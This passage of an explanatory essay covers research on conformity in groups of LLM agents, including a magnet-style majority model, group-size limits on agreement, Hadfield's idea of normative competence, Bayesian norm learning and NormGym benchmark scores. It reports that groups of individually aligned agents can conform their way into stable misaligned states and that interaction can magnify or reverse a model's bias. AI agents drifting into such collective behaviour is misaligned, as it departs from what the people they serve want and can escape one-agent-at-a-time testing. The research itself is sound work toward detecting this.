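Here *m* is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly agents follow the more popular choice. The function tanh turns any number into one between -1 and 1. Suppose 60% of a large group has chosen A, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent has a 69% chance of choosing A, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55%, and the group drifts back towards an even split. In general, a small majority tends to grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

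De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force weakens as a group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. According to ScienceAlert, the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models are several generations old, and more capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so current ones may have higher limits.

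Following the majority is sensible in the corridor, where the best side is whichever one other people use. It is riskier with norms of approval, because agents that copied one another add no new evidence of what people want. A newcomer that sees 900 agents behaving the same way may be seeing copies of one early accident. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that, in later work, conformity alone led groups of individually aligned agents into stable, misaligned states, and that removing the original cause did not necessarily reverse the change.

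In the magnet model, a group can keep choosing A even when each member prefers B. Replacing β*m* with β*m* - 0.5 represents this preference, and an agent facing an evenly split group then chooses B 73% of the time. But if β is 2 and a large group has already settled on A, about 90% of its members will continue to choose A. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal that the group stays with A.

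Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also found that interaction between agents can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or reverse the model's preference. City St George's reports that, with one pair of words, groups of six or more Llama agents settled on the word that a single agent was less likely to choose. The reversal didn't appear in smaller groups, so a test with five agents would have missed it.

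The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment had no right answer to find and could lose nothing by their choices, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would follow a majority when they had a reason not to.

### Norms that change after training

A detector trained on last year's judgements learns last year's norms, which may have changed since. Hadfield's main example is mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the expected behaviour kept changing. In her view, a norm is the current result of how everyone in a group behaves and of the institutions that settle disputes, from courts to conversations about who left the milk out. A designer therefore can't extract it from people's heads and store it as a fact, and an agent has to keep observing the group after training.

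This requires an ability Hadfield calls normative competence. A person who arrives in an unfamiliar community can usually work out what is acceptable there without a list of its norms. Hadfield contrasts a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for every box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the usual path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. The worker walks round it because they imagine losing pay or their good reputation. She proposes training agents to pay special attention to what a group punishes and which authorities it listens to. She also suggests building services that an agent could ask for an up-to-date ruling.

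A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions could drift away from human interests if AI agents increasingly ran them. Hadfield replied that agents can follow human institutions without taking part in them. This distinction will be hard to maintain if there are many agents, because by her own account a norm depends partly on how everyone behaves, and newcomers will observe the agents' behaviour too.

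An agent that keeps observing must also decide how quickly to forget. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner watches neighbours leave or take apples worth 1 point. After 100 acts of restraint, it would have to see 156 thefts before it thought the rule more likely gone than not. If each new observation reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, 13 thefts would be enough. But a learner that forgot this quickly would also abandon a rule that was still in force during a brief wave of thefts. Punishment can help it tell such a wave from a real change in the rule. If people still scold the thieves, the rule probably stands, which supports Hadfield's advice to watch what a group punishes.

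NormGym, which Hadfield co-wrote, tests part of this ability. Its 50 hidden rules fall into four families, and the table gives each model's success rate in the layout where it learned the rule. The last column gives GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate when the researchers told it the rule.

| Family | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
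| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Each social group uses its own door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |

The models did best overall on access rules, which depend only on where an agent goes. Allocation rules can require a newcomer to track which groups other agents belong to or which seats they have taken. People also found these hardest, with the best human attempts averaging 67%. The models applied what they had learned fairly well in a new layout, where Claude Opus 5's overall success rate fell by 4 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 3.

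Li and colleagues kept each rule fixed and didn't let the models revise their beliefs during the final tests, so NormGym doesn't measure whether a model would detect a changed norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 of the 200 learning steps, then mostly stopped improving while still partly wrong, even though the models kept breaking the rules and being punished. Models that learn so little from new punishments when the rule is fixed seem unlikely to adapt well when it changes.
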